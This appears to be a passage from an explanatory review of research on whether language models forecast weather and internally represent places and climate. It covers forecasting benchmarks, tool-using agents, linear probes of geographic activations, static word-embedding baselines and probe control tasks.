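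GPT-4o moved the expert model's predictions towards the 30-year average, although copying them unchanged would have cut its error by 70%. For Atlanta, the expert model predicted 0.5 to 0.6 inches of rain on 11 and 12 October, when rainfall did rise, but GPT-4o lowered this to between 0.1 and 0.2 inches. It also lowered peaks that the expert model had wrongly predicted in Phoenix and Tucson.

Wang and Karimi suggest that GPT-4o fell back on averages because it learned patterns in text and not physical processes. The version without data cannot show this, since no forecaster can do much better than the average without knowing today's conditions. The version with the expert's forecast is more informative, but moving a forecast towards the average can be sensible. A standard way to combine the two is

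best estimate = average + k × (forecast − average)

where k is 1 for a perfectly reliable forecast and 0 for a useless one. The prompt did not mention how reliable the expert model was. Daily rainfall eleven days ahead is close to unpredictable, so a well-informed meteorologist would have chosen a k near 0, as GPT-4o in effect did for Atlanta. The surprising result is the expert model's accuracy. It saw only past temperatures and rainfall, which contain almost no information about a storm that far ahead, and all of the tests began on the same date.

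When GPT-4o had no data, its monthly forecasts had a correlation of 0.86 with the 30-year averages. When the researchers gave it the true future values of three climate indices, including one that tracks El Niño, the correlation fell to 0.62, so the model responded to the information, but its forecasts became less accurate. The loss of accuracy is stronger evidence against GPT-4o's grasp of climate than its tendency to stay near the average, although such indices are only loosely related to a single city's rain.

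A more recent study, *Evaluating Large Language Models for Forced Outage Risk Prediction* (2026), found that language models made little use of weather forecasts when predicting power failures. At a range of 12 hours, adding a forecast raised the score of one conventional machine learning method from 0.61 to 0.67, where 1 is perfect. The language models improved only marginally and seemed to rely mostly on current conditions. They had not been trained on outage records in the way that the conventional methods had, so they may not have learned how much weight to give a forecast.

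Tests in which a language model forecasts from gridded weather data are also rare. *CLLMate* (2024) tested 23 multimodal models on predicting weather events and their consequences from such data, and concluded that the task was feasible but required models designed for it. Direct tests of how well 2026 models forecast rainfall or temperature unaided are hard to find, perhaps partly because language models no longer need to forecast without help.

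### What an agent gets from its tools

An agent is a language model that can call other software and act on the results. An agent asked for tomorrow's temperature in Cairo can get a forecast from a weather service or run an AI weather model, a neural network trained on atmospheric data to predict the next state of the atmosphere. The answer may be excellent, but the knowledge of how the atmosphere changes is in the other system. The language model only has to choose the right tool, use it correctly and interpret the output.

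*Zephyrus* (Varambally, Fisher and colleagues, 2025) tested language models with and without tools on 2,230 questions about ERA5 data. The questions ranged from finding the warmest continent at a given moment to writing a forecast for the United States. With tools, the models could write programs, read the data, look up places and climate averages, and run an AI weather model named Stormer and a simplified physical simulator. GPT-5.2 answered 17.6% correctly from the text of the question alone and 58.9% with the tools.

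The lower figure, 17.6%, is a poor measure of what GPT-5.2 knows about weather. In the text-only version, the model had no weather data, and the paper's sample questions identify the time by an index number instead of a date, so it could hardly have inferred the season. It scored 48% on a group of questions, many of them yes-or-no, and 9% on the rest. Much of the gap between 17.6% and 58.9% comes from access to the data.

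To find out what each tool contributed, the team removed them one at a time from an agent that used another OpenAI model, gpt-oss-120b. On a small set of questions about the value of a variable hours or days ahead, the agent scored 33% with all the tools and 0% without Stormer. It still had the current data and could have predicted no change, but an answer counted as correct only if it was within 0.05 standard deviations of the true value, or roughly 1 °C for temperature. The 0% therefore shows that the agent could not replace a weather model, but its answers may not have been far off.

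The researchers also replaced Stormer with a tool that returned the actual future weather. The score rose from 61% to 83% on questions of medium difficulty, many of which only required the agent to fetch a forecast and report a number. It did not improve on the hardest questions, which included writing reports and finding extreme weather (38% with Stormer and 35% with perfect forecasts). The main obstacle on those questions was how the agent used the forecast.

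In one failed case, GPT-5.2 had data up to 13 December 2003 and had to say where extreme weather would occur over the next two days. It ran Stormer, searched for the lowest pressure on Earth, and found a storm in the Bering Sea, so it named Alaska and Kamchatka in Russia. The recorded disaster was a storm across the southern United States, which the agent never examined because its pressure was not as low. A forecaster would know that very low pressure is common over the North Pacific in December, and that a weaker storm over populated land can do more harm.

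The benchmark also includes questions about how a single change to the atmosphere at some place would affect a variable there after a given time. The correct answer comes from running the simulator twice, with and without the change. GPT-5.2 did poorly because it did not call the simulator, even though its instructions recommended doing so for such questions. Calling it would have shown good tool use, but not that the language model could work out the effect itself.

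### Why answers leave the mechanism open

None of these studies looked at the models' activations. Their results limit what could be going on inside the models, but several mechanisms could produce the same answers.

Suppose a model correctly predicts frost after a clear evening and no frost after a cloudy one. It may represent how much heat the ground loses and adjust for the clouds, or it may have learned from thousands of gardening columns that clear nights bring frost. Either mechanism would produce the correct predictions, so *VisualFLIP* does not claim that its tests measure how a model reasons. A purely verbal rule is less plausible when a model succeeds on unfamiliar combinations of conditions, since no text will have covered all of them. GPT-5.5's results on AtmosCoder-Bench provide such evidence for textbook calculations. But a model can calculate correctly by writing equations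 into a program, without internally representing the air they describe.

Failures are also ambiguous. A model may write "trough" for "ridge" because it misread the chart's contours, even if it represents both concepts well. GPT-4o's forecasts could look like averages because it relies on stored rainfall figures and doesn't represent atmospheric dynamics, or because it reasonably treats rain as unpredictable so far ahead.

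A model's explanation of how it reached an answer can be wrong. GPT-5.5's explanation gave one set of coefficients, but its program contained another, and the researchers could catch the discrepancy only because they had the program. When a model answers directly, there is no program to check, so researchers need probes and interventions to read the sequence of activations that leads to the answer.

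## What do probes find about places and their climate?

Most probing studies of places test whether models represent a place's location, not its weather. They are still relevant to climate because location is a good predictor of temperature. This correlation is also the main difficulty in this research, because a probe that seems to detect a city's temperature may only be detecting its location.

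### A map from place names

Early probes found only limited geographic information in language models, the largest of which had 345 million weights. Gurnee and Tegmark later probed Llama-2 models with up to 70 billion. They collected the names of 39,585 places around the world, including cities, lakes and buildings, from DBpedia, a database built from Wikipedia, and kept only those whose Wikipedia article had at least 5,000 views in three years. Two more sets covered 29,997 places in the United States and 19,838 in New York City. For every layer, they fitted ridge probes that predicted latitude and longitude from the last-token activations.

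The table shows R² on places left out of the probes' training data. The probes use activations from 60% of the way through each network. The nonlinear probe is a neural network with one hidden layer of 256 neurons.

| Places | Probe | Llama-2 7B | Llama-2 13B | Llama-2 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World | linear | 0.881 | 0.896 | 0.911 |
| World | nonlinear | 0.897 | 0.916 | 0.926 |
| United States | linear | 0.799 | 0.825 | 0.864 |
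| United States | nonlinear | 0.819 | 0.824 | 0.869 |
| New York City | linear | 0.219 | 0.237 | 0.359 |
| New York City | nonlinear | 0.204 | 0.230 | 0.312 |

Accuracy generally rose through the first half of the layers and then levelled off, probably because the network first has to combine the tokens of a name and work out which place it refers to. Larger models did better. The Pythia models did much worse than Llama-2, which Gurnee and Tegmark suspect is because Pythia was trained on 300 billion tokens instead of 2 trillion. Adding a question such as "What is the latitude and longitude of" before the name made little difference, so the model seems to retrieve the location whether or not anyone asks for it. Adding ten random tokens before the name, however, lowered the scores more than the researchers expected.

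The New York scores are low partly because few texts mention a particular school or bus depot. Chu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Geographic Memory to Spatial Generalization in Large Language Models*, also found low scores within cities in newer models. They asked three open models to describe locations in Los Angeles and London, and compared the answers with descriptions from Airbnb listings. Two of the models scored below a baseline that picked a listing at random, and the third scored only slightly above it. The comparison is a little unfair to the models, because the score rewards similar wording and a random listing is already worded like a listing. Still, both studies suggest that models represent the geography of the world much better than that of any one city. This matters less for climate than for locating buildings, because average temperatures usually differ little across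 a city.

The nonlinear probe improved R² by at most 0.02, and it did worse in New York. Gurnee and Tegmark take this as strong evidence that Llama-2 represents location linearly, or at least that a linear probe can read nearly everything a more flexible one can. *Textual Supervision Enhances Geospatial Representations in Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports the same for models that process photographs. But in *Can LLMs Learn to Map the World from Local Descriptions?* (2025), nonlinear probes were more accurate. For a model trained on shortest routes between places, the average error was 18.68 map units with a linear probe and 3.01 with a nonlinear one.

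### Leaving out whole countries

To check whether the probe relied only on each place's country, Gurnee and Tegmark left one country at a time out of the probe's training data. They measured the result by proximity error. For a given place, this is the share of all places whose predicted positions are closer to that place's true location than its own predicted position is. A perfect probe would score 0, and random guessing would score 0.5.

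For Llama-2 70B, the average error rose from 0.071 to 0.164 when a country was left out of the probe's training data. For American states it rose from 0.121 to 0.188, and for the boroughs of New York from 0.262 to 0.433, which is close to chance. The probes usually placed a missing country in the right direction from the others but at the wrong distance. Gurnee and Tegmark call this weak evidence that the model has learned locations while the probe memorises how to convert them into degrees. They also concede that the model might store a hierarchy of larger regions. A feature for "Scandinavia" would help a probe place Norway even if its training data included no Norwegian towns. Barenholtz repeated the analysis with static word embeddings and found that Llama-2 outperformed them mostly by getting the country right.

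The same could happen with temperature. A probe trained without any Norwegian towns might correctly predict that Norway is colder than Germany and still get Norwegian temperatures wrong by several degrees.

### A neuron that matters for climate text

Gurnee and Tegmark also looked for single neurons whose weights point in nearly the same direction as the probe. They found several whose values track location for cities, natural landmarks and buildings. These neurons developed during ordinary next-token training, which the researchers regard as very strong evidence that the model uses location.

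In an appendix, the researchers set one of these neurons in Llama-2 7B to zero and looked for the Wikipedia passages where the model's next-token predictions worsened most. The top ten were all about climate. In seven of them, the next token was Aw or Am, the codes for tropical savanna and tropical monsoon in the standard Köppen climate classification. In another, it was the hottest month of the year somewhere, and in the remaining two it was a digit of a temperature. The loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts a token, rose by 1.8 to 2.1 in these passages. If the researchers used natural logarithms, as is usual, the probability of the correct token fell to between a sixth and an eighth of its original value. When they zeroed a second location neuron, the most affected passages were mostly about Europe.

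So at least one neuron that tracks location also helps predict text about climate. But most of the seven passages already named the climate in words, such as "tropical savanna climate", and the neuron may only have helped turn those words into a code. The paper also doesn't show what happens to the same passages when neurons unrelated to location are set to zero.

Gurnee and Tegmark call such representations basic ingredients of a world model. They say they have only conjectured, not shown, that these ingredients contribute to a fuller causal model used for prediction.

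### From an atlas to a globe

Latitude and longitude are awkward targets for a probe because longitude jumps from 180° to −180° in the middle of the Pacific. Two Fijian islands a short boat trip apart can differ by almost 360. jacob_drori (2024), in *There is a globe in your LLM*, avoided this by training probes to predict positions on a sphere:

x = cos φ · cos θ, y = cos φ · sin θ, z = sin φ

Here φ is latitude, θ is longitude and the Earth's radius is 1. With Llama-3-8B-Instruct and place names from Gurnee and Tegmark, the predicted positions were on average 535 miles from the true ones, measured in a straight line through the Earth. This is about the distance from Paris to Berlin.

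The post first removed roughly 7,000 of the 40,000 places because the model had failed to name their country. The model had correctly named the country of every remaining place, so the obvious baseline would be to guess the middle of that country, but the post doesn't report how accurate that would be. The post also raises the question of whether models use a globe when they reason about distances, which a probe cannot answer. Researchers have decoded both a flat map and a globe from this kind of activation, but neither result shows which one, if either, the network uses.

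In *Recovering Temporal and Geographic Signals from Language Model Embeddings*, Feuerstein, Klimkowski and colleagues (2026) looked for geographic order without training a probe. They used embedding models, which turn a whole text into one vector. They took two pairs of places from opposite ends of the map, subtracted one vector from the other in each pair, and added the differences to get an axis. They then scored other places by how closely their vectors aligned with it. With a Google model, the scores correlated with true latitude at 0.80 and true longitude at 0.94. This is good evidence that the geographic order is in the vectors, because an axis built from four places can fit far fewer chance patterns than a probe with thousands of weights.

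The order also held from Tokyo across the Pacific to Manhattan (0.93). The paper tentatively interprets this as a sign that longitude forms a loop, but an axis from "like Japan" to "like New York" could produce the same order without one.

### Features for regions

In *Geospatial Mechanistic Interpretability of Large Language Models*, De Sabbata, Mizzaro and Roitero (2025) gave Mistral-7B about 20,000 place names from Britain and Northern Ireland, Italy, and four north-eastern American states, each followed by its country, province or state. Without choosing a target in advance, they used Moran's I to look for parts of the activations that had similar values for neighbouring places. Moran's I is near 1 when neighbours are alike and near 0 when there is no spatial pattern.

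About 15% of the neurons in three layers scored at least 0.3. Many responded to several unrelated areas, so the team trained a sparse autoencoder on the middle layer to separate them. Only about 150 of its 32,768 features were active for any place name. Of those, 67 (more than 40%) had a clear spatial pattern, scoring at least 0.3.

One feature was high across southern Italy and low in the rest of the country, although the prompts named only provinces. Another responded to large cities, and a third to both north-eastern Italy and north-western England, for no obvious reason. The first feature could help a probe predict temperature, because southern Italy is warmer than the north. But the south also differs in dialect, food and income, and nothing in the study suggests that the feature represents warmth. The team did not test whether changing the feature affects the model's output.

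### Predicting temperature and rainfall

He, Nie and Ma (2025) built the closest thing to a climate probe in *Geolocation Representation from Large Language Models are Generic Enhancers for Spatio-Temporal Learning*, though their goal was to produce useful inputs for forecasting software, not to study what language models represent. They wrote a prompt for each of 100,000 locations worldwide, ran it through a language model and averaged the last layer's activations over all the tokens. They then used ridge regression to predict annual air temperature, annual precipitation and a monthly moisture index from these averages. They trained the temperature and precipitation probes on 80,000 locations and tested them on 20,000. They trained the moisture probe on 40,000.

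Besides coordinates, each prompt gave the address, from the street or neighbourhood up to the country, and the ten nearest places on OpenStreetMap within 100 km, with their distances and directions. The baselines were other models that convert text into vectors, given the same prompts. The table gives R² for the three climate variables and, for comparison, for women's average body mass index (BMI).

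| Model that processed the prompt | Temperature | Precipitation | Moisture | Women's BMI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 0.95 | 0.86 | 0.55 | 0.95 |
| Mistral 8x7B | 0.94 | 0.83 | 0.52 | 0.94 |
| GTE-Qwen2 7B | 0.91 | 0.76 | 0.43 | 0.90 |
| GTE-large | 0.80 | 0.61 | 0.25 | 0.83 |
| BERT base | 0.76 | 0.56 | 0.19 | 0.77 |

A longer 2024 version of the paper gives the RMSE for temperature as 14.32, without a unit. An R² of 0.95 means that the average squared error is 5% of the variance, so the temperatures must have a standard deviation of about 14.32 / √0.05, or 64. The standard deviation of annual temperatures on Earth is far below 64 °C, so the unit is almost certainly a tenth of a degree and the RMSE about 1.4 °C. By the same reasoning, the error for precipitation is about 300 mm a year.

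The probe's error of 1.4 °C and GPT-5's error of 3.5 °C, when Kuznetsov and colleagues asked it for July temperatures, come from very different tasks. GPT-5 had to produce a number itself, at points that included ice sheets and high mountains, whereas the probe learned from 80,000 true temperatures and then predicted more of the same kind.

Probes of Llama 3 clearly performed better than probes of BERT, a much smaller and older model. Some of that gap may come from Llama 3's longer activation vectors, because, as Barenholtz notes, a probe's R² tends to grow with its number of inputs. Even with a model as weak as BERT, a probe explained three-quarters of the variation in temperature when the prompt gave an address and the names of ten nearby places. He and colleagues varied the contents of the prompt only for social statistics in New York, where R² for income rose from 0.29 with the basic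 instruction to 0.62 with the address and ten nearby places. It is therefore unclear how much of the R² of 0.95 for climate depends on the added place names.

In *Large Language Models as a New Modality for Generalizable Earth Data Monitoring*, Nie, He and Ma (2025) extended the method to 25 global targets, from temperature to poverty rates. They report that linear regression on the activations outperformed leading methods based on satellite images and needed less data. They used the same kind of prompt. An example on their poster describes a spot in Chongqing, China, by its coordinates, its street and district, and eight nearby places, including a restaurant.

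### How far location alone can go

The BMI scores are a reason to be cautious about the temperature scores. The two sets are almost the same, yet nobody would conclude from the BMI scores that Llama 3 has an internal model of women's weight. Both quantities vary from region to region, so a probe can predict either from an activation that identifies the region well. *ProM3E* (2025), an ecology study that predicts temperature and elevation from location, notes that climate variables often change little across large areas.

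The way He and colleagues split their data makes this problem worse. If 80,000 training points were spread evenly over the world's land, the nearest one to a test point would typically be about 20 km away. Copying that point's temperature would work very well without any knowledge of climate, and a probe can do something similar by learning a typical temperature for each province or district.

This explanation requires more than the latitude found by Gurnee and Tegmark, because a linear probe cannot predict temperature well from latitude alone. Latitude runs from 90 at the North Pole to −90 at the South Pole, while temperature is highest near the equator and falls toward both poles. A linear probe can add and subtract its inputs but cannot drop the minus sign from southern latitudes. The table illustrates this with rounded annual mean temperatures for six cities. Its last three columns are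 predictions from formulas fitted to the same six cities.

| City | Latitude | Altitude (km) | Actual (°C) | From latitude | From distance to equator | From distance and altitude |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oslo | 60 | 0 | 7 | 17 | 8 | 7 |
| Cairo | 30 | 0 | 22 | 16 | 16 | 19 |
| Singapore | 1 | 0 | 28 | 16 | 24 | 31 |
| Bogotá | 5 | 2.6 | 14 | 16 | 23 | 13 |
| Buenos Aires | −35 | 0 | 18 | 15 | 15 | 17 |
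| Ushuaia | −55 | 0 | 6 | 15 | 9 | 9 |
| **R²** | | | | **0.00** | **0.59** | **0.92** |

The best straight line through latitude is almost flat and predicts 15 to 17 °C for every city, because the cold of Oslo and the cold of Ushuaia cancel out. Ignoring the minus sign gives

temperature = 24.1 − 0.27 × degrees from the equator

which gets Oslo about right but makes Bogotá 9 °C too warm. The last formula also includes the 6.5 °C of cooling per kilometre used earlier:

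temperature = 31.5 − 0.41 × degrees from the equator − 6.5 × altitude in km

It explains 92% of the variance across six hand-picked cities. We can't estimate the figure for 100,000 places from that result, but it shows that a high R² may require very little information.

Distance from the sea also affects temperature. Edinburgh and Moscow are both near 56°N, but coastal Edinburgh averages about 9 °C over the year and inland Moscow about 6 °C. The gap is much wider in winter.

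More than 70% of the points in He and colleagues' data are in Asia, Europe and North America, almost all of them north of the equator, where latitude and distance from the equator are the same thing. Latitude alone would therefore predict temperature much better on their data than on the six cities. But a separate probe trained and tested only within Africa, which the equator crosses, still reached an R² of 0.88 for temperature, so it must have used something besides latitude. That could be a representation of warmth or a set of regional features like the one for southern Italy, each with its own typical temperature.

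### The missing control

A fairer test would begin with the simple baseline suggested earlier for the July temperatures:

temperature = a + b × distance from equator + c × altitude + d × distance from sea

Researchers would fit this regression to the same training points as the probe and compare the two on the same test points, which would have to come from countries with no training points. If the probe did no better than the regression, its score would not be evidence that the activations contain any information about climate beyond the three quantities. If it did better, the next step would be to train a probe on the regression's errors, the part of each temperature that the three quantities leave unexplained.

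No study appears to have compared language-model probes with a regression on latitude, altitude and distance from the sea. For the global targets, He and colleagues compare language models only with other ways of turning text into vectors. Nie and colleagues mention comparisons with satellite-image methods and pretrained models of the Earth, but not with such a regression. The comparison would be easy to run, since the locations are public and altitude and coastline data are free.

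The most informative test would use places that match on all three quantities but have different climates. Lima, Peru, and Salvador, Brazil, are both on the coast, 12 to 13 degrees south of the equator and close to sea level, but Lima averages about 19 °C and Salvador about 25 °C because a cold current runs along the coast of Peru. The regression would predict nearly the same temperature for both. If a probe consistently got such pairs right in countries it had not trained on, it would be detecting information about climate as well as position. Even then, the model might have learned that information from descriptions of the weather, such as travel writing about Lima's grey skies.

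## Could word associations alone explain what probes find?

Texts about cold places tend to contain words such as "snow" and "heating". A probe could therefore predict temperature from the activations of a network that recorded only which words go with which place names. Static word embeddings, the baseline introduced earlier, help to show how much word associations can explain, because anything a probe finds in them must come from those associations. Most of the evidence is about where places are, and some is about their climate.

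### Early maps and a temperature scale

The idea that word statistics contain geography is older than large language models. In *Language Encodes Geographical Information* (2009), the psychologists Max Louwerse and Rolf Zwaan found that American cities that are close together appear in similar contexts in newspapers, and that this pattern is strong enough to produce a rough map.

Liétard, Abdou and Søgaard (2021), in *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?*, compared Word2Vec, a set of static embeddings, with five early language models. They trained probes to predict the coordinates of 3,527 cities, then trained the same probes on randomly shuffled coordinates, and reported how much smaller the error was with the real ones. With a small neural network as the probe, the error was 67% smaller for Word2Vec and between 42% and 59% smaller for the language models. With a linear probe, the larger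 version of BERT did slightly better than Word2Vec (56% against 50%). None of the probes located the cities accurately, and the average error was between 2,500 and 5,000 km. Word2Vec had one advantage over BERT, because it had learned from many times more text, all of it news, which mentions many places.

A method called semantic projection comes closer to weather. Grand, Blank and colleagues (2022), in *Semantic projection recovers rich human knowledge of multiple object features*, wanted to know whether static embeddings could rank things by a single property, such as size or temperature. For temperature, they took three words for one end of a scale (hot, warm, tropical) and three for the other (cold, cool, frigid). They subtracted each cold word's vector from each hot word's vector and averaged the nine differences to get one direction, t. An item with vector x then has the score

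score = x · t / ‖t‖

which is its position along the line from cold to hot. The team compared these scores with the average ratings of 25 people. No one trains anything on the ratings, so the method cannot overfit them.

Weather is one of nine categories in the preprint *Semantic projection* (Grand, Blank and colleagues, 2018), which lists 37 weather words, including blizzard, drizzle, heatwave and monsoon, and also earthquake and tsunami. With GloVe, another set of static embeddings, the scores for weather words correlated with people's ratings at 0.79 for danger, 0.51 for wetness and 0.47 for temperature. For temperature, the GloVe scores ranked two weather words in the same order as people's ratings for 66% of pairs, compared with 50% by chance.

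These correlations are moderate, and they measure agreement with what people believe about words. Coldness is practically part of the definition of a blizzard. The result for the 50 US states is more informative about climate, because coldness is not part of the meaning of "Minnesota". For the states, the correlation for temperature was 0.57, and 74% of pairs were in the right order. The team also collected temperature ratings for 50 world cities but dropped them because the raters hardly agreed with each other. The list included both Moscow and Dubai, so careless rating seems a more likely cause than real doubt about which cities are warm.

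### The temperatures of 100 cities

The first version of Barenholtz's paper, from March 2026, used measured temperatures instead of ratings. Barenholtz looked up the names of 100 cities in GloVe and Word2Vec, where each word has a vector of 300 numbers. GloVe's vectors come from counts of how often pairs of words occur near each other. Word2Vec's come from a small network that learns to predict a word's neighbours.

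Barenholtz trained a ridge probe to predict cities' mean temperatures from their word vectors, and tested it on about 20 cities left out of training. R² was 0.47 for GloVe and 0.62 for Word2Vec. So a probe can recover about half of the variation in temperature from vectors that contain only word associations.

The next step was to find out which associations the probe might be using. Cosine similarity measures how closely two vectors point in the same direction, and is 1 if they point in exactly the same direction. For each city, Barenholtz calculated

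similarity to "cold" − similarity to "warm"

As an invented example, suppose Helsinki's similarity is 0.35 to "cold" and 0.20 to "warm", and Bangkok's is 0.18 and 0.28. Helsinki then scores 0.15 and Bangkok −0.10. The real scores correlated with mean temperature at −0.79, which means that cities whose names were closer to "cold" tended to be colder. Squaring the correlation gives 0.62, so this two-word score accounts for about as much of the variation in temperature as the Word2Vec probe did, although nobody fitted it to temperature data.

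The last step was an ablation, which removes part of the vectors to see what the probe loses. Let u₁, u₂ and so on be perpendicular directions, each of length 1, that together cover the vectors of a list of climate words. Each city's vector x is replaced by

x′ = x − (x · u₁)u₁ − (x · u₂)u₂ − …

which no longer has any component along those directions. A new probe trained on what was left of the GloVe vectors had an R² of −0.17, down from 0.47. This suggests that the original probe depended on climate vocabulary.

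However, the probe has 300 weights and was trained on only about 80 cities. The test scores are also imprecise. If we treat R² as a squared correlation, the usual 95% interval for 20 cities runs from about 0.13 to 0.75 for GloVe and from 0.28 to 0.83 for Word2Vec. Word2Vec's higher score could easily be due to chance, and so could much of the drop in the ablation. The "cold" minus "warm" correlation is the most reliable of the three results because it has no weights to fit.

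The October version dropped the analysis of cities and the emphasis on temperature that came with it. It also states that all of its probes include an intercept (the constant b in the probe's formula), so some of the earlier probes may have lacked one. It includes a much larger ablation on the GloVe vectors of 33,500 places, with latitude and longitude as the targets. Removing the directions for 27 climate and weather words lowered R² for latitude by only 0.019, from 0.47, while removing those for 27 random words lowered it by 0.008. Removing the directions for country names had a larger effect, lowering it by 0.095, compared with 0.032 for the random words in that test.

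This is consistent with the March result, since latitude is not the same as temperature and many other words reveal latitude. But it shows how spread out geographic information is in these vectors. To determine how much of the temperature signal lies in words about climate, someone would have to repeat the temperature ablation on thousands of places, with random words for comparison.

### The same test on Gurnee and Tegmark's places

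For the October version, Barenholtz reused the place names and the training and test split from Gurnee and Tegmark's study, which had found a map in Llama-2, and ran the same kind of probe on static vectors and two language models.

Because static vectors ignore context, "Santiago" has the same vector whether the text is about Chile, Cuba or Spain. The vector for a longer name is just the average of its words' vectors. To address these limits, Barenholtz added vectors from Wikipedia2Vec, which has one for each Wikipedia article as well as for each word. The vector for the article on Santiago de Cuba has only that city's associations, but it is still static. The table compares the results for 5,984 test places. The within-country column shows how well the predictions order places from south to north inside the same country, with 1 being a perfect score.

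| Source of the vectors | R², latitude | R², longitude | Within-country correlation, latitude | Median error (km) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe, average of the words in the name | 0.48 | 0.55 | 0.07 | 3,480 |
| Wikipedia2Vec, average of the words in the name | 0.61 | 0.66 | 0.13 | 2,879 |
| Wikipedia2Vec, vector for the article | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.25 | 2,448 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.77 | 0.81 | 0.21 | 1,192 |
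| Llama-2-7B | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.36 | 758 |

GloVe vectors explain about half of the variance in location, and most of the remaining gap with Pythia disappears once the vectors refer to the right place. The article vectors match Pythia on R², but their typical error is twice as large. This is possible because R² depends heavily on the largest errors, so Pythia must place most names fairly accurately and a few very far from their true locations.

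The comparison somewhat favors the article vectors. Each vector is already matched to the right place, whereas a language model has to work out from the name which place is meant. The vectors also come from Wikipedia, the source of the list of places. Barenholtz therefore treats them as proof that fixed associations can contain this much geography, not as a fair comparison with a language model.

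Names of places further east have GloVe vectors closer to British spellings such as "organising" and "learnt", while names further west are closer to "ucla" and "purdue", both American universities. Names of southern places are closer to "dengue", a tropical disease. A place name's similarity to a single word can correlate with latitude or longitude at up to 0.45, and a probe can combine hundreds of these similarities. A temperature probe could do the same with words unrelated to weather.

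The paper makes similar comparisons outside geography. Vectors for historical figures' Wikipedia articles predicted their year of death with an R² of 0.80, compared with 0.82 for Llama-2-7B. Averaged word vectors also separated descriptions of pain from similar sentences without pain, although language models did so more accurately.

### What the language models still do better

Llama-2 does beat every static baseline on places, and most of the gain comes from the network's processing. Cutting its activations down to 300 numbers, the length of the static vectors, barely lowered its scores, so their greater length doesn't explain the gain. Averaging the pieces of a name doesn't explain it either. When Barenholtz averaged Llama-2's input vectors for those pieces, before any layer had processed them, R² was only 0.53 for latitude and 0.60 for longitude.

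That processing seems mainly to help the model identify the country. On a slightly larger set of test places, a predictor that knew each place's country and always gave the average coordinates of that country's training places would have an R² of 0.96 for latitude and 0.97 for longitude, which is better than Llama-2. When Barenholtz replaced each of Llama-2's predictions with its average prediction for places in the correct country, R² for latitude rose from 0.88 to 0.93, even though this removed all differences between its predictions for places in the same country.

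The predictions are weak within countries, where a correlation of 0.36 means they explain about 13% of the variation in latitude. A probe with this weakness could predict temperature well in a worldwide test and still fail to tell northern Chile from southern Chile.

Another of Barenholtz's tests, however, showed that Llama-2's activations contain more local geography than the headline scores suggest. The test removed from the activations everything that a linear function could predict from the country. Overall R² then fell to nearly zero, as expected, but a new probe trained on the remainder ordered places within countries better than the original probe had. The correlation rose from 0.35 to 0.55 for latitude and from 0.23 to 0.53 for longitude. Presumably, the original probe had mainly learned to tell countries apart, because differences between countries account for nearly all of the variance.

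Some of this local geography also comes from associations. After Barenholtz removed the part that static word vectors could also predict, the correlations fell to 0.46 and 0.39, compared with 0.54 and 0.52 after removing the same amount of random variation. Most of Llama-2's ordering within countries therefore remains after removing what it shares linearly with these vectors.

Barenholtz leaves open two explanations for Llama-2's remaining advantage over GloVe. Llama-2 may have a richer record of the same kind of associations, for instance because it can process whole phrases while GloVe counts pairs of words. Or it may have something of a different kind, such as a map that relates positions to each other. The comparisons cannot fully distinguish between these explanations, and Barenholtz does not claim that language models lack internal models of the world. The largest model tested was Llama-2-7B,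 from 2023, and current models may show a larger or different advantage.

### Leaving out a whole continent

If a model's representations contain a map, a probe trained on some regions should also work on a region it has never seen. Barenholtz tested this by leaving out each of five continents in turn and training probes on the other four. With every representation, the probes did worse than guessing the average. Llama-2's R² fell from 0.89 for both coordinates to −0.22 for latitude and −0.64 for longitude. GloVe scored −0.52 and −0.89, and the article vectors scored −0.03 and −0.68.

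Longitude is a slightly unfair test. With the Americas left out, almost all the training places lie east of the Atlantic and west of the Pacific, so the probe has no examples of how longitude continues west across the Atlantic. Llama-2's typical error in longitude for the Americas was 152 degrees. Latitude is a better test, because Europe is no further north than Canada, which was in the training data. Yet when Europe was left out, Llama-2's typical error in latitude for European places was still 34 degrees, enough to put London as far south as Timbuktu. Llama-2 may have a single direction for "north" that applies to every continent, but this probe didn't find it.

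Language models did slightly better on time. When Barenholtz left out whole periods of history, Llama-2 reached an R² of 0.19 for year of death, while every static baseline scored below zero. That score is low, but one would expect this kind of difference if language models had more than a sorted list of associations.

Nobody appears to have run the continent test for temperature, and a good score would be harder to interpret than for location. No ordinary word means "140 degrees east", but "cold" and "warm" mean the same on every continent. A probe could therefore learn in Asia to predict temperature from how similar a place's name is to those two words, then apply the same rule in Europe. A good score would rule out a probe that had memorised a typical temperature for each region, but not one that relied on word associations.

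### Control tasks and what they rule out

Probing static embeddings tests whether simple word statistics already contain the information. But a probe may also be flexible enough to learn a task by itself, whatever the activations contain. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) examined this problem in part-of-speech tagging, where a probe labels each word as a noun, a verb or one of 43 other types.

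For the control task, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random label. "Dog" might get label 17, and it then has label 17 in every sentence. No rule of grammar predicts these labels, so a probe has to memorise them word by word. Selectivity is the difference between the two accuracies:

selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

On ELMo, an early language model, a linear probe scored 97.2% on real labels and 71.2% on random ones, a selectivity of 26.0 points. A neural network probe with one hidden layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of 4.5 points. Its extra 0.1 points on real labels are little evidence about ELMo, since it could memorise most of the random labels too.

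Selectivity can also change which layer looks best. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but its selectivity was higher on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer makes individual words easier to recognise, which helps the probe memorise.

*Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions the assumption that success on random labels must come from the probe alone. Its method, which uses a prompt instead of a separate probe, scored 74% on the random-label control task, even though other tests suggested that the method learned very little by itself. If activations identify the word, they already contain most of what is needed to look up its random label.

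Random labels are a weaker test for places than for grammar. Hewitt and Liang's probe can succeed on random labels because the same words appear in both training and test sentences. In most studies of places, each name appears only once. If every city has its own random temperature, what a probe learns about Oslo doesn't help it with Nairobi, so on new cities it can do no better than guess the average. Liétard and colleagues could therefore use shuffled coordinates to measure how well a probe does by guessing.

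A high score compared with shuffled labels also does not show that the probe reads temperature. Shuffling breaks every link between the activations and the labels, including the one between latitude and temperature, so a probe that read only a city's distance from the equator would look highly selective. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, describes high selectivity as a sign that a representation genuinely encodes the target property, which is too strong a claim for climate.

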